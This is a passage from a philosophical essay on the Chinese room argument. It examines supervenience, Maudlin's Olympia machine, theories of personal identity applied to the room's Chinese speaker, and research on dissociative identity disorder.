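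The strength of this argument depends on whether "the symbol manipulator" means the operator, his activity or the whole system. Maudlin accepts a similar premise about the operator's activity but uses it to defend the possibility of a second mind. In Maudlin's example of a man who runs a toothache program, the toothache "would supervene on his activities" but wouldn't belong to him.

### Supervenience and five changes

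*A* supervenes on *B* when there can be no difference in *A* without a difference in *B*. For example, whether the minister in a newspaper photograph is smiling supervenes on the dots of ink. You can't turn his smile into a frown without changing some of the dots, but you can change a few dots in his tie and he will still be smiling.

Let *C*(*t*) be the Chinese speaker's character at time *t*, and *M*(*t*) the state of the symbol manipulator. The sceptic's premise is that, for any two times,

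if *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *C*(*t*<sub>2</sub>), then *M*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *M*(*t*<sub>2</sub>).

To refute the premise that the room's character can't change unless the symbol manipulator does, you need a case in which the character changes and the manipulator doesn't. A case in which only the manipulator changes is consistent with the premise.

The table lists five changes, on the assumption that there is a Chinese speaker and that her character consists of settled beliefs, desires, memories and traits, which she keeps when nobody is writing to her.

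| Change | Operator's character | Operator's activity | Whole system | Chinese speaker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new operator takes over and follows the same rules | A different person's character | Same steps, different hands | One part differs | Stays the same |
| Someone replaces the rulebook | Stays the same | Differs once he starts work | The rulebook differs | Changes |
| The operator's mood or beliefs change, but he still obeys | Changes | Same steps, perhaps slower | One part differs | Stays the same |
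| The operator makes mistakes | Stays the same | Some steps differ | Differs, and for longer if the mistakes get into the notes | Survives a few slips, but may change if the mistakes are regular or get into the notes |
| Someone alters the rules that the operator has memorised | Stays the same, apart from his memory of the rules | Differs once he starts work | Differs, because his memory is part of it | Changes |

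The sceptic's premise is false if the manipulator is the operator, understood as a man with a certain personality. Suppose that while he is asleep someone swaps the rulebook for one that describes a more spiteful woman. He notices nothing and his personality stays the same, but the letters change from kind to cruel. Her character can also change without a new rulebook. If a correspondent writes that her brother has died, the operator files some slips and she may grieve for a year, even if he is happy the whole time.

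Her character changed at midnight, before the operator's activity did. Nobody manipulates any symbols between midnight and morning on the night of the swap, yet if a letter had arrived and woken the operator, the reply would have been cruel. So although his activity is a better candidate than the operator himself for the basis of her character, the different squiggles his hand now writes can't account for the change. She can have a character while the operator sleeps, since people keep theirs in dreamless sleep.

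The premise is true of the whole system in all five cases, because the rulebook, the notes and the memorised rules are parts of it. But the system also includes the operator's whole personality, most of which makes no difference to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his traits "causally inert" in producing the Chinese answers. More exactly, her character depends on the stored information and on the rules as he actually carries them out, and her thoughts at a particular moment depend on his activity.

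The words "as he actually carries them out" allow for the operator's mistakes. If he miscopies one Chinese character in a reply, the room's correspondents will take it for a slip of the pen. If he makes the mistake in the notes, the room's personality may remember a brother she never had. If he always misreads the same rule, he is in effect following a different rulebook. A careless operator could therefore make her forgetful, but only through what he writes, and a careful operator with a misprinted rulebook would do her the same harm.

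His mood might also slow him down, though on Maudlin's account this wouldn't change her. Maudlin points out that a computer could go through one cycle every thousand years, and spend 999 of those years in pieces, without any change in its computation. He finds it "exceedingly odd" that such a machine might be conscious, but he can't turn this into an objection.

In the internalised room, the rules are in the operator's memory, so the room's character can't change without some change in him. This may be why the sceptic's argument seems stronger there. But only his memory for squiggles changes, and friends who talk to him in English wouldn't notice.

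### Replacing the operator

Cole used a change of operator to argue that the Chinese speaker isn't the operator. As Rapaport reports the argument, Searle could lose his job in the room and someone else could take over while the Chinese conversation continued. Suppose this happens at lunchtime, when the Chinese speaker is halfway through a letter. If she were the old operator, she would have left at lunchtime, but she goes on with the letter. If she were the new one, she would have arrived after lunch, but she remembers how the letter began. She can't be both operators, so she seems to be neither of them.

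This assumes that the same speaker finishes the letter. Someone who identifies her with the operator could say that a new speaker arrived with the new man and inherited the old speaker's notes. Whether a person survives such a change is a question about identity over time, but we can learn something from the example without answering it. Her memories, opinions and sense of humour all carry over, though the two men may have none of these in common. So her character doesn't come from theirs, even if one of them has to keep working to sustain it.

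Ordinary people depend on their brains in a similar way. A stroke can make a patient man irritable, and if his character supervenes on his brain, his temper can't change without some change there. Yet none of his neurons is patient or irritable, and we don't conclude that he has no character of his own. So even when the sceptic's premise is true, it doesn't support the conclusion.

### A part in a play

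It doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Sean Connery and Roger Moore both played James Bond, and Bond's taste in drinks came from the script, whatever the actors liked. A new script could make him teetotal. Most of the table would still be true if you replaced the operator with an actor and the Chinese speaker with Bond or Hamlet. So a critic can say the room's character is only a part someone is playing. Even Rapaport, who thinks the room does understand Chinese, compares a machine running a program to an actor playing a role.

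But dependence on someone else's work can't be what makes Hamlet a mere part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient called Otto (not the man with the notebook) who has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside the first one that fails. Neither man knows it, but Searle controls the artificial neuron by radio from the Chinese room. When a light comes on, he sets some valves and switches according to his program, and the artificial neuron does what the old one would have done. Otto's behaviour now depends partly on Searle, but nobody would say that Otto has become a part that Searle is playing. As more neurons fail and are replaced, Searle may end up doing the work of most of Otto's brain. A critic who thinks that Otto's mind fades as this happens needs some reason other than Otto's dependence on Searle.

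The operator, unlike an actor, doesn't understand his lines, and this affects what we can blame him for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he follows the instructions in his notebooks and unknowingly controls a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo. He isn't guilty of anything, whereas an actor who really stabbed a colleague during a duel scene could be blamed.

So if the Chinese speaker is only a character, her author is more likely to be whoever wrote the rulebook. This fits Searle's 1989 claim that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". On this view, any wit in a letter from the room comes only from the programmers.

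The view that the programmers meant every answer the room gives is least convincing when a letter is about something they never thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Schank's program, whose short answers could rarely surprise the people who built it, with large language models, which can produce paragraphs that surprise their builders. Such surprises make it harder to attribute every answer to the programmers, though they aren't evidence of a mind, since dice also surprise the people who throw them.

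Several of Searle's critics add that a running program is more than a set of formal symbols, because it makes things happen. Chalmers parodies the argument that programs are formal and so can't produce meaning. In his version, recipes are formal and nothing formal is enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a crumbly cake. The parody shows that Searle can't infer what a system running a program is like just from what programs are like. But a cake is crumbly partly because of the flour and butter, and Searle thinks that minds also need the right materials.

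A functionalist can draw a better distinction between Hamlet and the Chinese speaker. Hamlet's grief doesn't cause his next line, because Shakespeare has already written it. In a program that models a whole speaker, her grief would be a stored state that affects what she remembers, what she notices in a letter and what she writes back. This answer depends on causes inside the system, but a machine can run a program even when hardly any of its parts affect one another.

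### Maudlin's Olympia machine

Maudlin invented such a machine in 1989 and called it Olympia, after the automaton with whom Nathanael falls in love in E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*. His target is the view that running the right program is enough for conscious experience. Chalmers defends a similar view, which he calls computational sufficiency in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Maudlin argues that these claims can't all be true:

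- There is a program such that anything that runs it on a certain input has a toothache while it does so.
- Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- What a thing experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity that goes on during that period. An object that takes no part in this activity makes no difference.

His example is a Turing machine. To run a program, it has to go through the right internal states and visit the right places on its tape in the right order. It must also be able to respond correctly to entries it doesn't actually meet. You might expect this last requirement to call for a great deal of extra activity, but Maudlin shows how to meet it with almost none:

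1. Start with a machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. She could be clockwork, and as big as the solar system. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each of which is either full or empty.
2. Record one run of the program. Rearrange the troughs so that they stand side by side in the order in which Klara visits them. If she returns to a trough, put another one at the later place and join the two with a pipe, so that their levels always match.
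3. Remove Klara and put in a simple arm that travels along the row once. It has a hose for filling the troughs that Klara would have filled, and it knocks open the drains of those she would have emptied. The arm does this regardless of what is in them.
4. Put a copy of Klara at each trough, with a block of wood between her gears to hold her at the step she would have reached there. Add one more copy to carry on when the arm gets to the end.
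5. Put a float in each trough and connect it by a chain to the block. A latch holds the float until the arm arrives. If the water is at the same level as in the recorded run, the float stays where it is. If not, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops.

Olympia is all this equipment together. She runs the program, because she responds to any arrangement of the troughs as Klara would have. When the troughs are set as they were for the recorded run, the arm travels along the row, filling and emptying them. The floats stay still, the chains hang slack, and none of the copies of Klara moves.

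Olympia is running the program, so she should have a toothache. But the idle copies take no part in the activity, so she should still have it if someone removes them. Then only the arm is left. It does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, so it isn't really computing anything and shouldn't have a toothache.

Maudlin also describes smaller changes that have the same effect. You could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each Klara, so that the Klara would jam if its block ever came out. Or you could run Olympia repeatedly while the chains rust, until they are so weak that they would break if a float pulled them. No float ever does, and the arm moves exactly as before, but Olympia is no longer running the program and the toothache should suddenly stop.

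You might answer that the rust does change the physical activity, because it changes what would have happened. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. If you take out pins that the ball never comes near, the same causes still move it along the same path, although a harder push would now send it somewhere else.

The same difficulty can arise in the Chinese room. If someone glues together two pages of the rulebook that the operator won't need this afternoon, the operator will do exactly what he would have done anyway, but he can no longer carry out the whole program. If the Chinese speaker enjoys a joke this afternoon only because the operator is running that program, gluing the pages ends her enjoyment. Her enjoyment would also end if the operator privately resolved to throw away any slip with a certain squiggle on it, even if no such slip arrived.

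This is much less puzzling for character than for enjoyment. If the glued pages contain her rules for dealing with salesmen, the glue changes what she is like, because she would no longer be curt with one. People have traits that nothing ever tests. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding also seem to depend on what someone would do, but he points out that people use these capacities on particular occasions. Olympia might write the same sentence in the same way whether or not the pieces of metal are in place, but mean it only when they are out of the way. So the problem remains even for someone who gives up on artificial toothaches and claims only artificial understanding.

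Someone who still thinks the program is enough could reject Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on activity. The awkward consequence is that you might be conscious on one occasion and not on a later one, even though every neuron in your brain fired in exactly the same pattern both times, because someone had since cut a connection that neither pattern used. Rejecting the claim would also weaken the argument that replacing neurons one at a time can't remove a mind. Maudlin says this argument relies on similar intuitions about what could matter to experience, and if an untouched piece of metal can matter, copper wires in place of nerve fibres might matter too.

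Another option is to say that the activity is enough for a mind, whatever would have happened otherwise, but then a replay might have one. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which scientists separate the neurons of a brain, scatter them across the universe and fit each with a cartridge that makes it fire on schedule. The neurons fire in the old pattern, but none of them affects any other. Maudlin thinks a computationalist should deny that these neurons are still running the brain's program. The reason would be that running a program also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

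Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, defends the computational theory differently, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the computations actually carried out. The idle copies of Klara affect what Olympia would do with other inputs, so they may be irrelevant to the toothache if experience depends on the computation that actually takes place. But the arm does the same things with or without the copies, so anyone who defends the theory this way must either accept that the arm alone could have a toothache or explain why its movement counts as a computation only when the copies are there.

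Maudlin says that Olympia leads to Searle's conclusion that having a mind takes more than running a program. He still rejects Searle's argument from the room, and his own argument doesn't count against a conscious brain of silicon or water pipes, in which the parts actually affect one another. It also doesn't count against a mind in the Chinese room, because what the operator writes next depends on the notes he has just read. A defender of the second mind can therefore require the right pattern of causes as well as the right program. Maudlin leaves open whether such a pattern would be enough, or whether a mind also needs something like the electrochemistry of neurons, which a man with a rulebook couldn't supply.

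## What makes the Chinese speaker one person over time

Suppose the room contains someone who understands Chinese. Over twenty years, operators retire, the notes fill new notebooks and programmers correct the rules, but her friends outside believe they are still writing to the same woman. Whether they are right depends on what makes anyone the same person over time. Philosophers designed their theories of personal identity for human beings, and some fit her much better than others.

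### Locke's day-man and night-man

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, distinguished the idea of a person from that of a "man", or human being. A man is a living animal of a certain shape. A person is a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself as itself at different times and places. Locke thought that only consciousness makes someone the same person over time, so you are whoever did the things you can still be conscious of having done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that a person goes where their consciousness goes. If a prince's soul moved into a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler.

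Locke didn't think a rational being had to be human. He retold a story about a parrot in Brazil that supposedly told the governor, Prince Maurice, that it looked after the chickens. Locke thought that if all parrots had always talked like this, people would have taken them for a race of rational animals, but not for men. So he could accept a Chinese speaker with no human body of her own, as long as she was conscious.

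Locke also allowed that the same consciousness might pass from one thinking substance to another, which would let the Chinese speaker survive a change of operator. He imagined two consciousnesses that share one body but can't communicate, one active by day and the other by night, and thought the day-man and the night-man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. If the Chinese speaker is conscious at all, she and the operator are two people by the same test, because the operator isn't conscious of making jokes in Chinese and she isn't conscious of shuffling slips.

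Locke's day-man and night-man take turns, but the operator is awake while the Chinese speaker thinks, even in Block's nine-to-five version of the room. Locke also held that two things of the same kind can't be in the same place at the same time, and in the internalised room both people seem to be in one head. A follower of Locke could answer that Locke applied this rule to substances, such as bodies and souls, and denied that counting substances tells us how many persons there are.

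### Psychological continuity

Memory doesn't connect every stage of a person's life. Olson's *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her career but nothing from her youth. If memory determines identity, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student. That violates the transitivity of identity, which Cole's proof also relied on.

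Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century, including Derek Parfit, have replaced memory with a broader relation. Two people at different times are psychologically *connected* if the later one's mental states depend in large part, and in the right way, on the earlier one's. Memory is one such connection, but most of your beliefs this morning also exist because you held them last night. Two people are psychologically *continuous* if a chain of connections links them, even if the first and last links have nothing in common. On the commonest version of the theory, a person *x* who exists now is the same as a future person *y* if and only if

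*y* is psychologically continuous with *x*, and nobody else who exists at the same time as *y* is.

If functionalism is true, the Chinese speaker can have beliefs, and her letters this week depend on what she believed last week. So she is as good a candidate for a person as anyone whose beliefs last. The theory treats her and the operator as two people because none of his opinions or memories becomes hers. His mental states do affect hers, since he helps to cause her next thought when he remembers that page 40 comes next. But his belief about page 40 doesn't become her belief, so this isn't the right kind of dependence to make them one person.

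### Animals, brains and bodies

Olson rejects this approach because he thinks we are animals. A human animal existed as an embryo before it had any mental states, and if surgeons moved its brain to another head, the animal would stay behind without a brain. On his view, you are the same over time because one organism's life continues.

Animalism is a view about human beings, and it allows for inorganic people, such as gods or intelligent robots. So the Chinese speaker could be a person even though she isn't an animal. But Olson expects artificial thinkers to be related to computers as we are to our bodies, so if we are animals, she would be a piece of equipment. In the original room, that might be the operator, the rulebook and the papers together, but in the internalised room it could only be the operator's own organism. An animalist then has to say that the operator understands Chinese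 without realising it, as Rapaport thought, that nobody there understands it, as Searle thought, or that some part of the operator understands it, though Olson doubts there is a good way to decide which part.

Other philosophers think that a person goes where the brain goes. The Chinese speaker has no brain of her own. If surgeons moved the operator's brain into a new body, he would go with it, and she would stay in the room with the rulebook, which would need a new operator. In the internalised room, though, the memorised rules are in his brain, so they would both wake up in the new body. We couldn't tell them apart by following the brain. If each person *is* a whole brain, which is a stronger claim, they can't be two people.

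Lynne Rudder Baker held that a body constitutes a person without being identical to that person, as clay constitutes a statue. One can survive changes that the other can't. Schechtman (2017) explains in *Personal identity* that this view gave defenders of psychological theories an answer to animalists, who had complained that those theories couldn't explain how persons are related to human animals. Olson cites Baker for the suggestion that computers could also constitute thinkers. If so, the room could constitute the Chinese speaker, who would then be neither the room nor the operator. The internalised room is a harder case, because one human body would have to constitute two people at once. A lump of clay can constitute a statue of Descartes one week and a statue of Plato the next, but it is hard to see how the whole lump could constitute both at the same time.

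The table applies these theories to three things that might happen to her, assuming that she exists and that the rules are on paper. For the animal and brain views, the room's equipment counts as the counterpart of her body or brain.

| Theory | The work stops for a year | Two operators continue from copies | Someone gradually rewrites the rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Same person, if she remembers her earlier life | No clear answer | Same person as far back as she remembers |
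| Psychological continuity without branching | Same person | She ceases to exist and two new people begin | Same person, if enough carries over at each step |
| Human animal | Same equipment, which doesn't think for a year | She stays with the original equipment, if it survives | Same equipment, whatever happens to her character |
| Brain | Same person, if what does a brain's job survives | She stays with the original papers, if they survive | Same person, if the papers count as the same "brain" |
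| Constitution | Same person, if the stored information is enough to preserve her | Depends on whether copying can move a person | Depends on which mental changes a person can survive |

### A year without letters

Suppose the operator locks the room and comes back a year later. To continue where he stopped, he needs the rulebook, the notes and a record of how far he had got (Rapaport's state vector). If he has all three, the next character he writes is the one he would have written a year earlier. The Chinese speaker finishes her sentence, probably unaware that a year has passed. If he has lost only the scratch paper, she may be like someone who can't remember the minutes before an accident.

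Locke's account allows for interruptions like this. He pointed out that sound sleep interrupts everyone's consciousness, and that people sometimes recover memories they had lost for twenty years. The Chinese speaker is also one person over time on the continuity theory, because her old beliefs cause her new ones through the notes in the room.

It is less clear whether she exists during the year. Locke held that nothing can have two beginnings, which suggests that if she exists at the start and end of the year, she must exist throughout. Yet during that time the room contains only paper. Many people would say that a watch stops existing when it is taken apart and exists again when it is reassembled. A continuity theorist who prefers to avoid gaps can say that she is in something like dreamless sleep, with her beliefs stored in the notes. On either view, the same woman can begin and finish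 the letter.

### Two sets of the same papers

On Monday night someone makes two photocopies of the rulebook and all the notes, then shreds the originals. On Tuesday one operator starts work with a set in Leeds, and another with a set in Bristol. Both speakers remember Monday's letters and intend to send a friend the dumpling recipe they promised. By Friday only the Leeds speaker has heard that the friend is getting married.

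Let *M* be Monday's speaker, *L* the speaker in Leeds and *B* the one in Bristol. Both *L* and *B* are psychologically continuous with *M*. If continuity were enough for identity, *M* would be both *L* and *B*, so *L* would be *B*. But *L* knows about the wedding and *B* doesn't, so they are two people. *M* therefore can't be both of them, and nothing seems to make her one rather than the other.

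Philosophers usually discuss this problem by imagining that surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different empty head. Doctors sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, so it is plausible that one half is enough for survival. In the Chinese room, photocopying the papers would raise the same problem without any surgery.

Locke came close to the problem when he imagined someone's consciousness leaving with a severed little finger. The finger would then be the person who had cared about the whole body the day before, and if the body acquired a new consciousness, the finger wouldn't be responsible for what the body did. But Locke gave the old consciousness only to the finger. The speakers in Leeds and Bristol both have it, and he thought that one thing can't be in two places at once. He also admitted that he couldn't rule out someone seeming to remember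 what another person did. He trusted God not to let people suffer for other people's actions in this way, but operators have no similar protection when someone makes photocopies.

Parfit and others add the condition that a person survives only if there is no branching. On this view, *M* ceases to exist and *L* and *B* are both new people. The condition avoids the contradiction, but it makes *M*'s survival depend on what happens in another city, since she survives in Leeds if the Bristol operator never starts work. This is the "lack of competition" that Perry's characters argue about. It was easy to reject as an account of who the operator is, because he and the Chinese speaker exist at the same time, but it is harder to reject here because *M* comes before her two successors.

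The condition has a worse consequence if nobody shreds the originals. *M* ceases to exist as soon as someone else starts work with a copy, even though the old operator goes on working in the old room. A continuity theorist could avoid this by denying that photocopying preserves a person. Philosophers disagree about whether you could similarly move to another brain if a machine copied your mental states into it. But copying is already part of the Chinese speaker's ordinary life. Whenever a sheet is full, the operator copies the figures onto a clean one and throws the old one away. It would be odd if the speaker survived this routine copying but not photocopying.

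The philosopher David Lewis defended another solution, that there were two people all along. *L* and *B* shared their lives up to Monday night, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Nobody dies on this account, but Monday's letters had two authors who couldn't have known that they were two. If someone had made ten working copies, ten people would have been in the room on Monday, so you can't know how many were there without knowing what happened on Tuesday.

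Parfit concluded that identity matters less than we think. Suppose *M* knew on Monday what was going to happen. On the no-branching view, she could save her life by having one set of papers burnt, but it is hard to see why she should want that, since either successor would have her memories and send the recipe. Parfit thought we have reason to want there to be someone in the future who is psychologically continuous with us, whether or not that person is us. This seems the most sensible attitude to the case, although it does not answer the original question about identity.

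Animalists avoid the problem by denying that copying can move a thinker. If the Chinese speaker was the original equipment, she is in neither Leeds nor Bristol. Likewise, if two new operators memorise copies of the rules from an old operator's head, neither becomes the old operator's organism. The drawback is that she wouldn't survive as a copy even if only one were made, although all her friends would insist that she had.

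### A rulebook rewritten at night

A change of personality over time isn't enough to make someone a different person. Suppose the programmers change one rule every night, and after some years the witty woman of seventy-two writes like the dull young man who hates China. Her friends complain that she isn't the same person any more. People say the same about a friend who has become bitter, and they mean that the friend still exists and has changed.

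If the programmers change only her style and opinions, she may reread her old jokes and wonder why she thought them funny. She still remembers making them, so by Locke's test she is the person who made them. The continuity theory again agrees with common sense that she is the same person, because so much else about her stays the same.

The programmers might then replace her memories, one a night, until the speaker remembers a childhood in Seoul and nothing of Chengdu. She is then no longer the same person by Locke's test, but she still is by the continuity theory, because each night's speaker inherits nearly everything from the one before. If the programmers had put the finished rulebook and notes in the room in one night, there would have been no such chain, and the old speaker would have ceased to exist. So whether she survives depends on how the change happened, even though the final papers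 are the same either way.

This resembles Locke's example of an oak, which is still the same oak after growing from a plant to a great tree, though its matter has changed. If someone had dug up the plant and put a great tree in its place, the tree would be a different oak. It is harder to say how much the programmers can replace in one night and leave the Chinese speaker the same person. They could change two of her memories, or fifty, or half of them. When she changes her own mind after reading a letter, her new opinion depends on her old ones, but an opinion the programmers write in depends on the programmers. The more they replace in a night, the less her later memories and opinions depend on her earlier ones, and there seems to be no exact number of changes at which she becomes a different person.

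### Access and control

Cole faced a similar question about how many minds there are at one time. His test was psychological integration, by which mental states belong to the same mind to the extent that they have access to one another and jointly control speech and action. Your memory of a burnt tongue and your wish for coffee belong to the same mind because together they can make you blow on the cup. The two speakers in the Kornese room share no information, so Cole counted two minds.

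The operator and the Chinese speaker are also clearly two people by this test. In the internalised room, the operator can recall every slip, but he can't use what it says. If a slip records that the Chinese speaker's friend is getting married, he won't think of buying a present. He controls whether she writes, since he can quit, but his opinions don't affect what she writes. This separation could break down if he slowly learned Chinese at work. He might begin by recognising a few characters, then follow the conversations, and finally add remarks of his own.

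The programmers could similarly join the two halves of the Kornese room by letting the speakers share one more file each night. There are two minds on the first night, and there seems to be one bilingual mind once everything is shared. Cole conceded that there may be no exact threshold between one mind and two. Access and control can also occur separately. The Korean speaker's dislike of China might make the Chinese speaker's letters colder without her knowing why, or she might be able to read all his memories without ever acting on them. Patients with split brains or dissociative disorders may be somewhere in between in similar ways.

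The clear cases remain clear even though there is no threshold. Two firms can merge one department at a time, with no exact moment at which they become one firm, but they were two firms before the merger began. But conceding that there is no threshold is more troubling for people than for firms, because it seems to imply that at some stage there is no definite answer to how many people are in the room.

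### Pruss's argument against artificial persons

The philosopher Alexander Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, a paper with the same title as Cole's, argues that persons can't be indefinite in this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a person, questions about its identity always have objective answers, even if nobody can find them out.
2. If a computer or robot were a person, some questions about its identity would have no objective answer.
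3. So no computer or robot is a person.

He supports the first step by pointing out that responsibility presupposes identity, since you are responsible for an action, in the ordinary first-person sense, only if you did it. For the second step, he asks several questions about an imaginary robot called Robby.

One question is whether Robby exists while he is switched off. Pruss finds a strong case that he does, because a sleeper is still a person and Robby keeps his capacity to think. But he also finds a strong case that Robby doesn't, because the off switch might work by pushing out the battery, and Robby seems to be gone without such an important part. Pruss tests the idea that stored memories keep Robby in existence by supposing that someone prints them on paper, destroys the electronic copy and later has a trained monkey type them back in. He thinks Robby clearly doesn't exist while there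 is only the printout. If so, the Chinese speaker, whose memories are always on paper, doesn't exist during her year without letters.

Pruss also asks how many electronic persons there are when ten computers run the same intelligent program on the same input, while an eleventh would correct any that deviated but never has to. In the Chinese room version, ten operators answer the same letters from the same rulebook, and an inspector checks their work without ever finding a mistake. There could be ten Chinese speakers, or one made up of the whole group. If there are ten and the group is an eleventh, then adding an inspector who never intervenes created a person, which Pruss finds absurd. Like Maudlin's idle copies of Klara, the inspector affects only what would have happened in other circumstances.

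Pruss's third question is where Robby goes if someone restores his data on two computers at once, which is the problem of Leeds and Bristol again.

The argument about the switch is the weakest, because a question can have good arguments on both sides and still have an answer. At least one of the arguments must be mistaken, and a continuity theorist, for instance, can reject the assumption that Robby must be active to exist. The other two cases are harder. If a robot is nothing more than its hardware and software, they plausibly have no objective answer.

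But Pruss sees that the same questions arise for us, such as whether someone in a coma still exists, how many people a pair of conjoined twins are, and where you would go if surgeons put the halves of your brain into two bodies. If we are only molecules and the information they encode, he says, these questions don't always have objective answers either. He concludes that we must also have souls, and that computers could be persons only if they had souls too, which he thinks improbable.

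The best reply starts from this admission. Without souls, the argument counts against human persons as much as artificial ones. Someone who doesn't believe in souls therefore has to say either that there are no human persons or that questions about a person's identity sometimes have no answer. The second is far easier to believe. You can be sure that you are a person reading this sentence without knowing what would happen to you if surgeons divided your brain, or even whether that question has an answer. If your identity can be indefinite in strange cases, the Chinese speaker's can be too.

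Someone who believes in souls could still accept Pruss's conclusion, but the examples of photocopiers and off switches don't show that a room has no soul. Pruss says only that a soul seems unlikely to appear when somebody assembles a robot. Anyone who thinks human beings receive souls would need a further reason to conclude that nothing else could receive one.

His point about responsibility remains, since it seems unfair to blame someone for something she didn't do. Suppose the Chinese speaker borrowed a hundred pounds on Monday. The lender can ask Leeds and Bristol for fifty pounds each without deciding which of them, if either, is the borrower. Blame is harder to divide. If she also told a cruel lie on Monday, both speakers remember telling it, and each may feel ashamed. Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning one used to assign actions and their merit. He held people accountable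 for whatever past actions they are conscious of as their own, so by his test both speakers owe an apology for the lie.

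## Divided minds in people and characters in language models

Block and Cole both likened the internalised room to real cases of multiple personality, and Cole also cited patients whose surgeons had separated the two halves of their brain. If one head can hold two minds, a second mind in the operator's head is less far-fetched than Harnad suggested. But much of the evidence about these patients makes the comparison harder to use than Block and Cole supposed.

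### Dissociative identity disorder

Psychiatrists now call multiple personality dissociative identity disorder. *Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Spiegel, 2025) summarises the criteria in DSM-5-TR, the current American diagnostic manual. Patients have two or more personality states, with a marked break in their sense of who they are and of control over their actions. They have memory gaps that go beyond ordinary forgetting, and their symptoms cause serious distress or interfere with their work or relationships. The clinician must also rule out other explanations, such as epilepsy, alcohol, an accepted religious practice or, in a child, an imaginary friend.

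The diagnosis doesn't require the clinician to decide how many people the patient is. Under the previous edition's wording, reproduced in Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Dissociative Identity Disorder*, the evidence of separate states can come from other people's observations or from the patient's own account. So a diagnosis can show that a woman experiences herself as divided without establishing whether two minds share her brain.

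Clinicians also disagree about the cause. Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, describe a trauma model, in which a child copes with severe abuse by detaching herself from it. In one version, her personality splits into parts that keep the traumatic memories and parts that get on with daily life and know nothing about them. The rival sociocognitive model emphasises suggestion. A patient with unstable moods and a shaky sense of who she is looks for an explanation, and comes to believe through films, websites or a therapist's leading questions that she is made up of several parts. Her distress is real on this account, but she misinterprets it as a division within herself. A newer theory, the schema mode model, combines elements of both. On this model, everyone moves between states of mind, such as a frightened one and a self-critical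 one, but these patients do so more abruptly while avoiding reminders of their trauma.

Spiegel favours the trauma explanation, citing studies in which more than 70% of patients had a history of childhood abuse or neglect. Those studies don't settle the dispute, because under recent versions of the sociocognitive model patients may have suffered trauma, but it need not be a direct cause. Spiegel also cites a link between the patients' amnesia and a smaller volume in part of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Bachrach and Huntjens object that the researchers measured amnesia with questionnaires instead of memory tests, and that a structural abnormality would be a strange cause of reversible memory loss.

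Block and Cole need something like the version of the trauma model in which the personality really splits. On the other two accounts, the patient seems to be one person with mistaken beliefs about herself, and schema therapists avoid treating her identities as separate people. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether memories stay with the identity that acquired them.

### Memories that cross between identities

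The patient's own report is what is in dispute, so psychologists have used indirect tests of whether memories cross between identities. One identity learns a list of words. The patient then switches to another identity, who says she knows nothing about the list and learns a second one containing words of the same kinds. If memories don't cross, no words from the first list should appear when she recites the second. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, report that some did, and that two hours later the second identity also recognised words from the first list.

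Remembering a word list is different from remembering one's own life, however, and two case studies had suggested that identities don't share personal memories. In one, a 31-year-old woman reported no abuse in her usual identity, while a nine-year-old identity reported abuse but no memories of recent years. Huntjens and colleagues point out that patients may be able to recall memories they don't mention, so they designed a test that doesn't rely on what patients choose to report.

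They recruited eleven women with the disorder, two of whom they later excluded. Each patient answered questions about topics such as her favourite food and her best friends, first in an identity that remembered a traumatic past and then in one that didn't. Two weeks later, the second identity learned three target words, such as "pancakes". She then saw words on a screen and had to press "yes" for the targets and "no" for everything else. Some of the "no" words were that identity's own answers, some were the other identity's answers, and the rest were irrelevant. People take slightly longer to say "no" to a word that means something to them. The table gives the mean reaction times in milliseconds for the patients, for healthy women and for amateur actors who pretended to have the disorder.

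| Words that needed a "no" | Patients (9) | Healthy women (27) | Actors (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 462 | 449 | 471 |
| The other identity's answers | 487 | 452 | 497 |
| The tested identity's own answers | 491 | 480 | 525 |

The healthy women had no other identity, so their times in the second row are for more irrelevant words, which hardly slowed them down. The patients took about 26 milliseconds longer over the other identity's answers than over irrelevant words, although they said they didn't know those answers. Huntjens and colleagues conclude that the information had passed between identities without the patients realising it.

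Nine patients is a small sample. The patients' slowing on their *own* answers was meant to show that the test worked, but it wasn't statistically significant. The actors also slowed down on the other identity's answers, although they were trying not to, so the result can't distinguish a sincere patient from someone who is pretending.

*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) came closer to making that distinction. Twelve patients each listened to one short story in one identity and another in a second identity. In one story they surfed the internet at home, and in the other they fed ducks in a park. They repeated each sentence in the first person, as if it had happened to them. Fourteen actors did the same while feigning the disorder, with a shopping voucher as the prize for the most convincing performance.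 The researcher who tested both groups didn't know who was acting.

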